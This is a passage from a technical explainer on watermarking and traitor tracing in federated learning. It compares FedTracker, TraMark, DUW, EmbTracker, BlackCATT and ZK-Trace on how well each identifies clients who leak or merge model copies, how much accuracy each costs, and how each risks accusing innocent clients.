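|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | | |
| Hospital A | + | − | + | − | 1 | 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| Hospital B | + | + | − | − | 1 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.6 |

The usual measure, the Hamming distance, counts the wrong bits and ends in a tie. But the bit that contradicts hospital A has barely crossed zero, while the bit that contradicts hospital B is clearly wrong. FedTracker takes this into account with a fingerprint similarity score:

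S = min(δ, b₁f₁) + min(δ, b₂f₂) + … + min(δ, b_N f_N)

The limit δ prevents one very strong bit from outweighing several wrong ones, which is why the fourth bit adds 0.5 rather than 0.9. The group scores each client and names the one with the highest score.

Shao and colleagues tested both measures in 16 combinations of network and number of clients. In 14 of them, both measures identified the right client for every copy. In the other two, the similarity score still made no errors, but counting wrong bits identified the right client for only 90% of the copies in one and 23% in the other. The 23% result came with 30 clients, but the same network had no errors with 50, so the number of clients alone does not explain it.

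### What FedTracker does to accuracy

Adding the group's watermark can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In tests with ten clients, Shao and colleagues applied WAFFLE to two image-recognition networks with batch normalisation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.8% to 27.9% for AlexNet and from 89.9% to 21.3% for VGG-16. They explain that the server has no real photographs, so it trains the network only on noise patterns, and the network forgets its original task. They add that batch normalisation makes this worse because the noise has a very different mean and variance from photographs. When Tekgul and colleagues tested WAFFLE on CIFAR-10, they used a network without batch normalisation.

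The collapse doesn't always happen. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), who introduced TraMark in *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, also ran WAFFLE with AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and measured an accuracy of 89.16%, compared with 89.15% without a watermark. Their AlexNet probably had batch normalisation too, since they used it to test FedTracker and an attack that requires such layers. The collapse may therefore depend on details of the retraining, such as whether the layers keep adapting to the noise.

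FedTracker freezes the batch-normalisation layers while the server embeds the group's watermark. The server also tracks the overall direction the global model has moved since training began. If a retraining step would push against that direction, the server removes the opposing part of the step and keeps the rest. This second measure improved accuracy by up to 3.2 percentage points. With both marks in place, accuracy stayed within 1% of the unmarked model's.

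In its own paper's tests, FedTracker traced every copy correctly, with 10 to 50 clients, strings of 64 to 512 bits, and both similar and uneven client data. But even the largest run tested only 50 copies, so the true error rate could still be nearly 6%.

Every model in the tracing tests came from one of the clients. The tracing rule always selects the client with the highest score, even if the model came from somewhere else. An investigator must therefore confirm that the model carries the group's watermark before looking for a culprit.

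### How TraMark keeps the marks apart

A thief who sells access to a model through an online service has no reason to hand over the model file. TraMark therefore gives each client's copy its own triggers, so that a stolen copy can be traced through queries alone.

Averaging makes it difficult to keep a different mark in each client's copy. Suppose the server marks the copies by raising a parameter by 0.3 for hospital A, lowering it by 0.3 for hospital B and leaving it unchanged for hospital C. If the hospitals return models that still contain these changes, averaging cancels them. Marks made with real triggers tend to blend rather than cancel, so all clients start the next round with a model that has partly learned every client's mark.

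The result can be a watermark collision, in which two clients' copies respond to the same triggers in nearly the same way. Xu and colleagues define it with a measure of difference, Div, between the answers y of two copies i and j. A collision occurs if

average of Div(yᵢ(x), yⱼ(x)) ≤ σ

for the triggers x of either client, where σ is a chosen threshold. An investigator who finds a leaked copy in this situation may be unable to tell the two clients apart, or may name the wrong one.

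TraMark prevents blending by setting aside a small part of the model for the marks. Training begins with ordinary FedAvg, which runs for the first half of the rounds in the standard set-up. The server then selects the 1% of parameters closest to zero as the watermarking region, on the assumption that they matter least for the main task. The other 99% form the main-task region, and the division then stays fixed.

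In each later round, the server calculates a separate model for every client i:

new θᵢ = θᵢ + M_m ⊙ (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n + M_w ⊙ Δᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model that client i received at the start of the round, and Δᵢ is its update. The masks M_m and M_w are lists of ones and zeros that select the main-task region and the watermarking region, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose three hospitals send updates of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for the same parameter. If the parameter is in the main-task region, it rises by the average, 0.5, in every copy, as under FedAvg. In the watermarking region, it would instead rise by 0.2 in the first hospital's copy, 0.3 in the second's and 1.0 in the third's.

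The server then trains each copy briefly on that client's triggers, changing only the watermarking region. The triggers should be unrelated to the model's real task, so for models that recognise photographs or clothing, Xu and colleagues used handwritten digits, with a different digit for each client. For instance, client 7's copy learns to classify handwritten sevens as class 7, which is "horse" in CIFAR-10. The other copies have never trained on sevens, so they put them in class 7 only by chance.

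To trace a leak, the investigator sends images of all ten digits to the suspect model and finds the digit for which it most often gives the expected answer. The client with that digit is the suspected leaker.

TraMark weakens clients' privacy because the server needs each client's own update for the watermarking region, so it can't use ordinary secure aggregation. Xu and colleagues accept this in exchange for accountability. FedTracker's server needs only the combined update to prepare the marked copies.

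Both methods also assume an honest server. The server creates all the marks and has a copy of every marked model, so a dishonest operator could leak one client's version and blame that client. A fingerprint match alone can't rule this out.

### Test results, and a disagreement about FedTracker

Xu and colleagues tested TraMark with ten clients and 100 triggers per client. They used four image datasets, divided each both evenly and unevenly among the clients, and ran every experiment three times. On average, TraMark traced 99.58% of the copies to the right client. The eight settings produced 240 copies, so this average amounts to one error.

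Average accuracy was 64.90%, compared with 65.44% under plain FedAvg, a loss of 0.54 percentage points. The averages are low mainly because the models reached only about 21% on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The largest loss in any setting was 1.4 points, on pictures of clothing.

These results depend on the number of triggers, the size of the watermarking region and when embedding starts. With 50 triggers per client instead of 100, correct tracing fell to 54%. Halving the watermarking region to 0.5% of the parameters reduced correct tracing to 84%. Enlarging it to 5% made tracing perfect but lowered model accuracy by about half a percentage point. Embedding the marks only after 70% of the rounds also led to more errors, because too few rounds remained for the copies to learn their triggers.

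The same experiments gave much worse results for FedTracker than its own paper reported. The table shows the figures for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and evenly divided data, the setting where the two papers overlap most.

| | Copies traced correctly by FedTracker | Clients training in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 100% | 40% |
| Xu and colleagues | 60% | All |

Xu and colleagues' figure fell to 50% with uneven data. They attribute the errors to how FedTracker inserts its keys and to its lack of protection against collisions after averaging. But this can't be the whole explanation, because FedTracker's own tests also involved averaging the marked models. FedTracker also traced every copy correctly in five of the other six settings that Xu and colleagues tried.

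Another possible cause is a violation of the rule that the clients' strings must together contain more bits than there are weights to hold them. At 128 bits each, 50 clients have 6,400 bits in total but ten have only 1,280, so the rule is easier to break in a small group. Xu and colleagues do not report the string length or the number of weights they used for FedTracker, so this explanation is untested. FedTracker traced every copy with ten clients in its original tests, so a small group does not by itself make the method fail.

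Xu and colleagues also found that FedTracker reduced accuracy by 4.19 percentage points on average, whereas the FedTracker paper reported a loss of less than one point. Most of the larger loss came from one test, on clothing pictures with unevenly divided data, where accuracy fell from 91.5% to 67.5%. Without that test, the average loss would be about 1.4 points. An independent replication with published settings would have to establish which results are typical.

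Neither set of tests measures the risk to innocent clients when the suspect model is unrelated to the group. Under TraMark's rule, even an unrelated model will do best on one digit by chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that the chance of a match with any particular client is one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for a model with ten classes. That is a thousand times the 0.01% rate that a group of 100 clients would need. Requiring a minimum number of correct answers, as WAFFLE does, would make such matches much less likely.

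### Trying to remove the mark

A leaker who suspects a mark can try to damage it before selling the model. The simplest attacks are pruning, which sets the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero, and fine-tuning, which continues training on the leaker's own data. An attack succeeds only if it destroys the mark while leaving the model good enough to sell.

FedTracker's strings passed this test. The similarity scores hardly changed after 30 passes of fine-tuning. Pruning the batch-normalisation layers damaged the model sooner than the fingerprint. When Shao and colleagues pruned 15% of these layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 90% to 73%, while the similarity score was still 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. When they let a client write a new random string over the old one, the scores fell to around 0.7, but the original client still had the highest score for all 50 copies.

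TraMark also withstood 30 passes of fine-tuning, and pruning up to 70% of the parameters did little harm to accuracy or tracing. The pruning result is surprising because TraMark puts its marks in the parameters closest to zero, which pruning removes first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two regions become closely linked during training. The server also chooses the region for the marks before embedding them, so the marked parameters may no longer be among those closest to zero by the end of training.

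Xu and colleagues had more success with a more specialised attack, reconstructive neuron pruning, which looks for the parts of a network responsible for a backdoor and removes them. On the clothing pictures, it reduced correct tracing from 97% to 70%, but the model's accuracy also fell by 18 points. On CIFAR-10, correct tracing fell from 100% to 90% and accuracy by only 3.5 points, a loss that some thieves might accept. Because TraMark's rule always selects a client, each failure points to an innocent one.

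Two clients can also locate the marks by comparing their copies, which differ only in the watermarking region. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues argue that standard methods of embedding marks are inherently vulnerable to clients who merge their copies.

### More clients than labels

TraMark gives every client its own label, so ten classes are enough for ten clients but not for 100. Yu and colleagues had already faced this problem in 2023, when they gave 100 clients of a CIFAR-10 model different trigger patterns. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so ten clients had to share each one.

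After four rounds of marking, at least 87% of the copies were traced to the wrong client. Yu and colleagues examined eight of the errors, and in seven of them the wrongly named client had the same label as the real one. Client 94's copy, for example, was traced to client 4. The trigger patterns differed too little to distinguish the marks.

Decodable Unique Watermarking (DUW) gives the model extra labels that exist only for the watermark. The server first uses a neural network called an encoder to hide a client's key in a set of unrelated images, with changes invisible to the eye. It then temporarily replaces the last layer of the global model with a decoder, which has at least as many possible outputs as there are clients. The server trains the rest of the model until the decoder responds to the images with that client's key. Finally, it puts the original last layer back and sends the model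 to the client.

The extra labels made tracing much more accurate. After one round of marking with 100 clients, DUW traced 6% of the copies correctly without the decoder and 100% with it. It still traced every copy correctly with 600 clients, although each copy then gave the right key for only 73% of its triggers. Marking lowered accuracy by between 0.03 percentage points, on CIFAR-10, and 2.3 points, on a collection of digit images.

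Yu and colleagues say DUW works without access to the suspect model's parameters, but the investigator has to replace the model's last layer with the decoder, which isn't possible if the thief offers only an online service. For that case they suggest adding a second watermark that is the same for all clients. The investigator can use it to show through queries that the model belongs to the group, but finding the leaker still requires the model file or a service that reveals the model's internal outputs.

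TraMark can still trace copies using only queries in larger groups of clients if the server adds outputs to the model before training begins. When Xu and colleagues doubled the outputs of a CIFAR-10 model from 10 to 20, tracing remained perfect and accuracy was 0.34 percentage points below plain FedAvg. They also trained a model with 100 clients on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The model reached 77.8% accuracy, and TraMark traced every copy to the right client.

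The server's workload grows with the number of clients because it has to train every copy separately. This took TraMark about 0.67 seconds per client on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.35 seconds for FedTracker. It therefore adds only about seven seconds to a round with ten hospitals, but at the same speed it would add almost two hours to a round with 10,000 phones, unless the server marked many copies at once.

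### One word per client: EmbTracker

In a language model, a mark can also go in the embedding table, which turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that the rest of the model can process. Changing the entry for a rare word has almost no effect on text that doesn't contain it. The table in Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the tests, has 32,000 entries, so there are enough words for many clients.

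*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this table to avoid training a separate mark for each client. The server first chooses a general trigger word and trains only that word's entry until the model gives a pre-arranged answer whenever the word appears. In Llama-2-7B, this entry has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model.

The server then assigns each client its own secret trigger word. Before sending a client its copy, the server replaces the entry for that client's word with the trained entry and restores the original entry for the general trigger word. Hospital A's copy now reacts to one word and hospital B's to another, although the server trained the entry only once.

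The marks don't blend because the clients never send them back. Clients usually adapt large language models by training small additional modules and leaving the original parameters, including the embedding table, unchanged. They return only these modules, which the server averages as usual. In each round the server also briefly trains the combined modules on the general trigger to keep the reaction strong.

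To trace a leak, the investigator asks the suspect model questions that contain each client's trigger word. EmbTracker names a client only if the model gives the pre-arranged answer to at least 90% of the questions with that client's word, and no other client reaches that threshold. This rule is more cautious than those of FedTracker and TraMark, which always choose the best match.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with ten clients on 11 collections of text or image questions, with data distributed both evenly and unevenly. The marked copies gave the pre-arranged answer to 95.2–100% of the questions containing their own trigger word. In the two collections for which the paper plots this over time, they reacted to fewer than 10% of the questions containing other clients' trigger words. Accuracy usually stayed within one or two percentage points of the unmarked model's, and the largest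 loss was 3.4 points.

TraMark did worse in the same experiments. The copies it marked responded to fewer than 90% of their triggers in four of the 14 settings where Zhao and colleagues could use it. The paper also gives percentages for FedTracker, but these are average similarity scores and don't show how often it identified the right client.

The marks survived most attempts to remove them. In almost all cases, copies trained further on other data still gave the pre-arranged answer to about 90% or more of the trigger questions. Pruning up to 30% of the parameters had little effect, and pruning more made the model useless.

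Zhao and colleagues also let a client add a second mark of its own. The copy then reacted to 98% of the questions with the original trigger and nearly 100% of those with the new one. To settle which mark came first, they propose registering every trigger and its date with a trusted authority.

These tests assume that clients don't know which word carries their mark. That may be hard to guarantee when the group starts from a published model such as Llama-2. Since the clients' training leaves the embedding table unchanged, a client could look for an entry that differs from the published table. Restoring that entry would remove the reaction to its trigger word without harming the rest of the model. The paper does not test this attack.

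## Clients who merge their copies: BlackCATT

Pruning and fine-tuning need only one marked copy, but two dishonest clients can also average their copies, parameter by parameter, and sell the result. Researchers call this collusion, and it requires no data and almost no computing power. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried several ways of damaging the marks in an image-recognition network, averaging two copies damaged them the most and still left the network accurate.

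One party can do this alone with a Sybil attack. By enrolling twice, it receives two copies with different marks and needs no accomplice.

### Why averaging spares the model but not the marks

Averaging two unrelated neural networks usually ruins them. A network's internal units can be in any order, so the fifth unit might respond to wheels in one network and to fur in the other. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why networks that started from the same parameters are different. Their units keep the same roles, and both networks tend to stay in one region of low error, so the point halfway between them usually has a low error too. For two trained models θ₁ and θ₂ with a common starting point, the survey gives the limit

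error of the averaged model − average error of the two models ≤ (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models and L measures how sharply the error can curve. Clients' copies differ by little more than their marks, so this distance is small.

The clients' copies differ only in their marks, so averaging the copies weakens the marks. In the four-bit FedTracker example, hospital A's string is + − + − and hospital B's is + + − −. Suppose the secret key gives 0.5, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.5 for A's copy, and 0.5, 0.6, −0.5 and −0.6 for B's. For the merged copy, it gives the averages, which are 0.5, 0, 0.05 and −0.55. The two bits on which the hospitals agree survive, and the other two almost vanish. An innocent hospital with the string + + + − would now have a similarity score of 1.05, the same as hospital A's and higher than hospital B's 0.95.

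One defence is to make merged copies worthless. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this for image generators in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*. They reordered, rescaled and changed the signs of some parameters differently for each user, in ways that left each copy's output unchanged. When two users averaged their copies of Stable Diffusion v2, a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones rose from 23 to 79. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues argue that clients with scrambled copies could no longer share useful updates in federated learning, so they reject this kind of defence and need marks that survive merging.

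### Labels drawn with a secret bias

BlackCATT uses Tardos codes, which are designed to identify at least one member of a group that mixes its copies, however the group mixes them. Film and music distributors can use such a code by dividing a work into segments and hiding one symbol in each. In a model, BlackCATT uses triggers instead of segments and class labels instead of symbols.

All clients share the same triggers, but each has its own list of labels for them. The server secretly draws a separate set of label probabilities for each trigger, such as 0.5 for "cat" and 0.1 for "horse", with none lower than a cutoff, τ. It then picks each client's label at random with those probabilities, so in this example about half the clients would get "cat" and about a tenth would get "horse".

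To investigate a suspect model, the server or an independent verifier sends it the triggers one by one and keeps a suspicion score for every client. Let p be the secret probability of the label that the model gives. The score changes by

- +√((1 − p)/p) if the client has that label
- −√(p/(1 − p)) if the client has a different label

With p = 0.1, a match adds √(0.9/0.1) = 3 and a mismatch subtracts √(0.1/0.9) = 0.33. With p = 0.5, a match adds 1 and a mismatch subtracts 1. A rare match counts for more because few innocent clients could have produced it.

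In the following invented example, hospitals A and B have merged their copies and hospital C is innocent.

| Model's answer | Probability | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.1 | horse, +3.00 | ship, −0.33 | ship, −0.33 |
| Cat | 0.5 | dog, −1.00 | cat, +1.00 | cat, +1.00 |
| Frog | 0.2 | frog, +2.00 | frog, +2.00 | truck, −0.50 |
| Deer | 0.1 | cat, −0.33 | deer, +3.00 | cat, −0.33 |
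| Total | | 3.67 | 5.67 | −0.17 |

Simone and Škorić (2011) point out in *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes* that these are the only formulas that give an innocent client's score on each trigger a mean of zero and a variance of one, whatever p is. With p = 0.1, for instance, the mean is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. After 250 triggers, an innocent client's total score will typically lie within about 16 points (the square root of 250) of zero, while a colluder's total tends to keep rising.

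### The accusation threshold

The verifier accuses a client whose score after t triggers exceeds

Z(t) = ℓ·[ 1/(3√τ) + √( 1/(9τ) + 2t/ℓ ) ], with ℓ = ln(1/ε)

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of accusing a given innocent client. BlackCATT takes this threshold from the analysis in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Skoric and Oosterwijk, 2012). That analysis uses inequalities that limit how far a sum of random numbers can stray from its mean.

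For a target of one in a million, ℓ is 13.8. With a cutoff of 0.01 and 250 triggers, the threshold is 13.8 × (3.33 + 6.88), or about 141, which is nine times the typical spread of an innocent client's score. It has to be this high because one chance match on a label of probability 0.01 adds almost 10 points. With a cutoff of 0.001, such a match can add 32 points, and the threshold rises to about 313.

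The verifier can compare the scores with the threshold after every query and stop at the first accusation. However, the one-in-a-million limit on the risk of accusing an innocent client applies to each comparison separately. Over 250 comparisons, that risk could in theory add up to 0.025%, which is above the 0.01% limit that a group of 100 clients would need.

Stopping early is useful because every query reveals a trigger. A thief who has seen a trigger can train the stolen model to answer it randomly, and the service may also charge for each query. Sharing triggers among clients saves many queries. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) estimates that finding one leaker among 100 users takes about 600 queries with separate triggers for each user and 18 with shared triggers.

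### The marking assumption

Tardos codes rely on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a work only where their copies differ. Two film pirates who received identical versions of a scene cannot tell that it contains a mark. The version used here also assumes that, where the copies differ, the pirates must choose one of the symbols they received. If hospital A's label for a trigger is "horse" and hospital B's is "ship", the merged model must output "horse" or "ship".

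This rule does not always hold for neural networks. Their outputs don't change in proportion to their parameters, so averaging a copy that outputs "horse" with one that outputs "ship" may produce a model that outputs "truck". Triggers that look like real photographs make this worse, because merging tends to restore the ordinary output. Later pruning or training can also change the outputs.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González measured these violations in 2023 on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. They trained 100 copies separately, without federated learning. When two users merged their copies, 4.3% of the merged copy's answers matched neither original. Fine-tuning the merged copy raised this share to 15.1%, and pruning 80% of the copy raised it to 31.7%. They still identified a colluder in every test, though this took more queries. The method worked only when all copies started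 from the same parameters, which colluders also need to merge their copies successfully.

Violations of the marking assumption mainly help the guilty, because an answer that belongs to none of the colluders lowers all their scores. Such an answer can match an innocent client's label only by chance, which the scoring formula already allows for. *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes* (2006) notes that the limit on false accusations holds even when the marking assumption fails, provided that the answers are independent of the innocent user's code. Federated learning makes that independence less certain, because clients' updates can spread their marks to everyone else.

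### The first federated versions

In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) tested the code in a federation of 100 clients, again on MNIST. The copies learned their labels perfectly, and the code identified every client that acted alone and leaked an unaltered copy. But when two clients averaged their copies, the code identified neither in 497 of 500 tests.

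The marks depended on a small number of neurons, which averaging easily disturbed. Dropout fixed this by switching off a random 20% of the neurons at each training step, so that the network couldn't rely on only a few. With dropout, the code identified at least one colluding client in every test, including those where groups of six also pruned the merged copy.

The same system included a white-box mark for finding the remaining colluders once a first accusation had led to the model file. The server assigns each client a direction in an abstract space, at right angles to every other client's, and pushes the client's parameters towards it. A model made by merging c clients' copies in equal parts should score 1/√c on each of those clients' directions, or 0.71 for two colluders and 0.41 for six, and zero on all others. In the tests, the mark identified all the colluders every time.

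In *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González needed fewer queries in most tests after shrinking less important parameters before embedding the labels. This work also used only MNIST and a small network. Dropout later failed to protect the marks in larger networks, which led to BlackCATT.

### How BlackCATT marks the copies

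BlackCATT, released in February 2026, keeps a separate copy of the model for each client throughout training. FedTracker, by contrast, can return to a single global model in every round and write new bit strings into it. Doing the same with triggers either disrupts the model's main task or leaves the marks too weak, because triggers have to change the model's behaviour.

Each client in the round trains its own marked copy. The server averages the changes and adds the average to every client's copy, including those of clients that did not take part in the round. Suppose a parameter is 0.9 in hospital A's copy and 0.7 in hospital B's because of their marks. If the average update is 0.5, the values become 1.4 and 1.2, which still differ by 0.2. The server needs only the average for this step, so secure aggregation might be possible, although Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues did not test it.

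The server then trains each copy to give its client's labels. At the same time, it simulates collusion by averaging the copy separately with those of five other clients and checking how the merged copies respond to the triggers. The goal is for every merged copy to give labels that belong to one of its two clients.

Let θⱼ be client j's copy and yⱼ its labels, and let θⱼₘ = (θⱼ + θₘ)/2 be the copy that j and another client m would produce by averaging. The server reduces the loss

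Lⱼ = E(yⱼ, θⱼ) + 0.1 · Σₘ min[ E(yⱼ, θⱼₘ), E(yₘ, θⱼₘ) ]

The error E is the cross-entropy, which for one trigger is −ln of the probability that the copy gives to the desired label. If a merged copy gives "horse" (A's label) a probability of 0.5 and "ship" (B's label) 0.2, the errors are 0.69 and 1.61. Training uses only the smaller error, so it raises the probability of "horse", which is already the more likely of the two. Training towards both labels would produce conflicting updates.

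**Adjusting the triggers.** The triggers start as images of random noise. In each round, the server changes their pixels slightly to reduce the total loss over all copies, but no pixel may move more than 64 brightness levels from its original value. The images gradually become easier for the copies to distinguish, so the copies need to differ less. This speeds up the marking and does less damage to the main task.

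**Keeping the copies compatible.** Because the copies never merge completely, they can become so different that an update that improves one harms another. This especially affects networks with batch normalisation. The BlackCATT+FR version (FR stands for "functional regularisation") runs each copy on a set of unrelated images and adds a penalty to the loss if the copy's outputs differ from those of the average of all copies. The server needs no labels for these images and no data from the main task. In most experiments, it used 500 pictures of artworks.

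Finally, the server returns the copies to the clients. Its workload is considerable because in every round it must process the triggers with each client's copy and five merged copies.

### Two colluders and five

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested the method with 20 clients, ten of which trained in each round. They used two image-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used 250 triggers and set a target of one in a million for false accusations. The cutoff was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for CIFAR-100. For each setting, they simulated 100 random collusions, or 50 when the colluders also fine-tuned the merged copy.

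Plain embedding, which trains each copy on its labels without BlackCATT's other measures, identified single leakers about as well as BlackCATT did but failed when clients merged their copies. At the end of training, BlackCATT caught at least one client in every two-client collusion. It remained mostly effective when the colluders took whole layers at random from different copies, although the collusions simulated in training used only averaging.

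Against five colluders, BlackCATT still caught at least one every time with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, but it missed 54% of the collusions with VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Larger groups are harder to trace because each answer supports the case against only some of the members. According to Skoric and Oosterwijk, the required length of a Tardos code grows with the square of the number of colluders, so five colluders need about six times as many triggers as two. The better result on CIFAR-100 may be due to its larger number of labels, which makes a match more informative, but the networks also differed.

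After pruning the merged copy, colluders can pool their data to fine-tune it. Detection was still likely with up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Stronger pruning let more of them escape but made the model less accurate.

All clients in these experiments had similar data. The method may work less well with non-IID data, which would be another cause of drift between the copies. It worked in tests with up to 60 clients, but both the main task and the marks took longer to learn.

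### Stealing a copy early

Clients receive a copy of the model in every round, so they can steal one before the last round. The table shows how many collusions BlackCATT missed when clients stole their copies earlier and the verifier used the final triggers, from round 1,500.

| Round of the theft | VGG16 accuracy | Missed, two clients | Missed, five clients | ResNet18 accuracy | Missed, two clients | Missed, five clients |
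|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 87.6% | 0% | 81% | 69.7% | 0% | 11% |
| 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

The accuracy figures are for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Two clients who merged their VGG16 copies from round 250 would escape tracing every time and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy.

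The problem arises partly because the triggers keep changing after the theft. With the triggers from round 250, BlackCATT missed 63% of the two-client collusions for VGG16 and 8% for ResNet18. A server should therefore save old versions of the triggers. But a verifier who doesn't know when the theft happened would have to try several versions, which takes more queries and creates more opportunities for a false accusation.

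More computation also improves detection. When the system adjusted the triggers five times per round instead of once, it could catch half of the two-client collusions on ResNet18 by round 125 rather than 255. The final triggers missed 43% of the thefts from round 250 instead of 72%, but the model's best accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.5%.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues treat a copy as protected once the chance of catching two colluders reaches about 50%. Simone and Škorić also consider that chance enough to deter people from sharing digital content illegally. A consortium may want a higher chance if a single theft could cost it the value of the whole model. Thieves can't measure their exact risk of being caught, but anyone who knows these results can reduce it by stealing early or bringing in more accounts.

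A thief may also recognise noise images as triggers and refuse to answer them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues made the triggers less conspicuous by starting from pictures of artworks and allowing smaller changes to the pixels, but the marking assumption then failed more often and the model became slightly less accurate.

### How often BlackCATT accuses the innocent

With a target false-accusation rate of one in a million, BlackCATT made no false accusations in the reported experiments. A few hundred tests can't confirm a rate that low, however. The theory behind the threshold also may not fully apply, because it assumes that the triggers are independent of the labels, and BlackCATT adjusts the triggers to fit the labels.

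Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore raised the target to 10%, so that errors would be frequent enough to count. When one or two clients leaked a model, the system accused no innocent clients. With five colluders, it accused an innocent client in 1% of cases in groups of 20 and 60 clients, and in 4.2% of cases in groups of 40.

BlackCATT also reports queries to 250 unmarked models unrelated to the group of 60 clients. About 8.4% of these models led to an accusation against at least one of the 60. That is only about 0.14% per client, far below the 10% target, which applies to each client separately. This suggests that the threshold is cautious.

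In some tests of BlackCATT, a different setting, κ = 100, repeatedly led to accusations against particular innocent clients. This happened mainly with VGG16, after the colluders had heavily pruned the merged copy and retrained it. The parameter κ controls how uneven the secret label probabilities are, and a high value makes all labels almost equally likely. The earlier MNIST experiments had used κ = 100 because it reduced the number of queries.

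This attack removes most of the marks, so the model classifies the triggers much like ordinary images. A client whose labels happen to match those predictions then looks guilty, and more queries only strengthen the false evidence against it. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues chose κ = 0.5 for their main experiments to reduce this risk.

The tests with a 10% target do not show that the error rate would fall to one in a million at the stricter setting. Instead of relying on such tests, *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit on false accusations from the bits recovered from the suspect model.

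## Limiting false accusations: ZK-Trace

An accusation is more convincing if a third party can check the calculation behind it. Karim and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany designed ZK-Trace, completed in September 2026, to allow such checks. It serves stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation and jointly train a model to recognise different kinds of jamming and spoofing (imitation of genuine signals). Anyone who obtains a leaked copy of the model can test which signals it fails to recognise.

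ZK-Trace puts two marks in the model, and they answer different questions.

| | Identity mark | Client fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The shared model, so every copy has it | Only the copy sent to one station |
| Written by | The station, during training | The server, after training |
| Known to | Everyone | The server, though a station may work out its own |
| Length | 128 bits | 512 or 2,048 bits |
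| Meaning of a match | The model contains this station's public mark | The model comes from the copy sent to this station |

A station's identity mark is a hash of its public credential. The station trains the hash's bits into the batch-normalisation weights, which FedTracker also uses. All ten stations' marks end up in the averaged model, where Karim and colleagues could still read about 95% of each station's bits correctly. By picking the best-matching mark, they identified 98% of the contributing stations on navigation data and all of them on CIFAR-10.

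### Proving a secret without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing the secret. ZK-Trace adapts its proof from *FedZKP* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which was designed to protect model owners from dishonest verifiers. If an owner proves ownership by showing a secret mark, the verifier can use that mark to claim the model. FedZKP hashes all clients' credentials into one mark, so it can prove that a model belongs to the group but can't identify an individual client.

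In ZK-Trace, each station creates a random table A of zeros and ones, a secret list of bits s, and a secret list e with exactly 128 ones among its 1,024 bits. It publishes A and

y = A·s ⊕ e

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Without e, anyone could find s by solving ordinary linear equations. With e, no known method can do so in a realistic time.

To prove that it knows s and e, the station picks two random lists, v and f, and a random way to shuffle a list. It then makes three commitments, whose contents the verifier can't see and the station can't change.

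- Envelope 1 holds the shuffling rule and A·v ⊕ f.
- Envelope 2 holds f in shuffled order.
- Envelope 3 holds f ⊕ e in shuffled order.

The verifier chooses two envelopes at random, and the station opens them.

- With envelopes 1 and 2, the verifier can remove f and check that the rest, A·v, is a combination of A's columns.
- With envelopes 1 and 3, the verifier also adds y. The result should be A·(v ⊕ s), which is again a combination of A's columns.
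- With envelopes 2 and 3, the verifier gets e in shuffled order and can count its 128 ones, but not tell where they belong.

The random lists hide the secrets in every case. Someone who doesn't know the secrets can prepare envelopes that pass two of these checks, but not all three. A cheater therefore has at most a two-thirds chance of passing one round and a (2/3)ᵈ chance of passing d rounds.

ZK-Trace uses 331 rounds and replaces the verifier's choices with a hash of the envelopes and the complete model. The station can then prepare the proof without the verifier, and nobody can reuse the proof for a different model. A cheater could keep trying new envelopes until the hash selected favourable checks, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. A proof takes about 37 seconds to produce and occupies 0.6 megabytes.

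### What the marks and the proof leave open

An identity mark doesn't prove that a station trained the model, because anyone can copy a public mark. When Karim and colleagues copied a victim's mark into a model, every bit matched. A valid proof shows only that the claimant holds the secret behind that mark, so the claimant could give the same proof for a model that someone else trained and marked.

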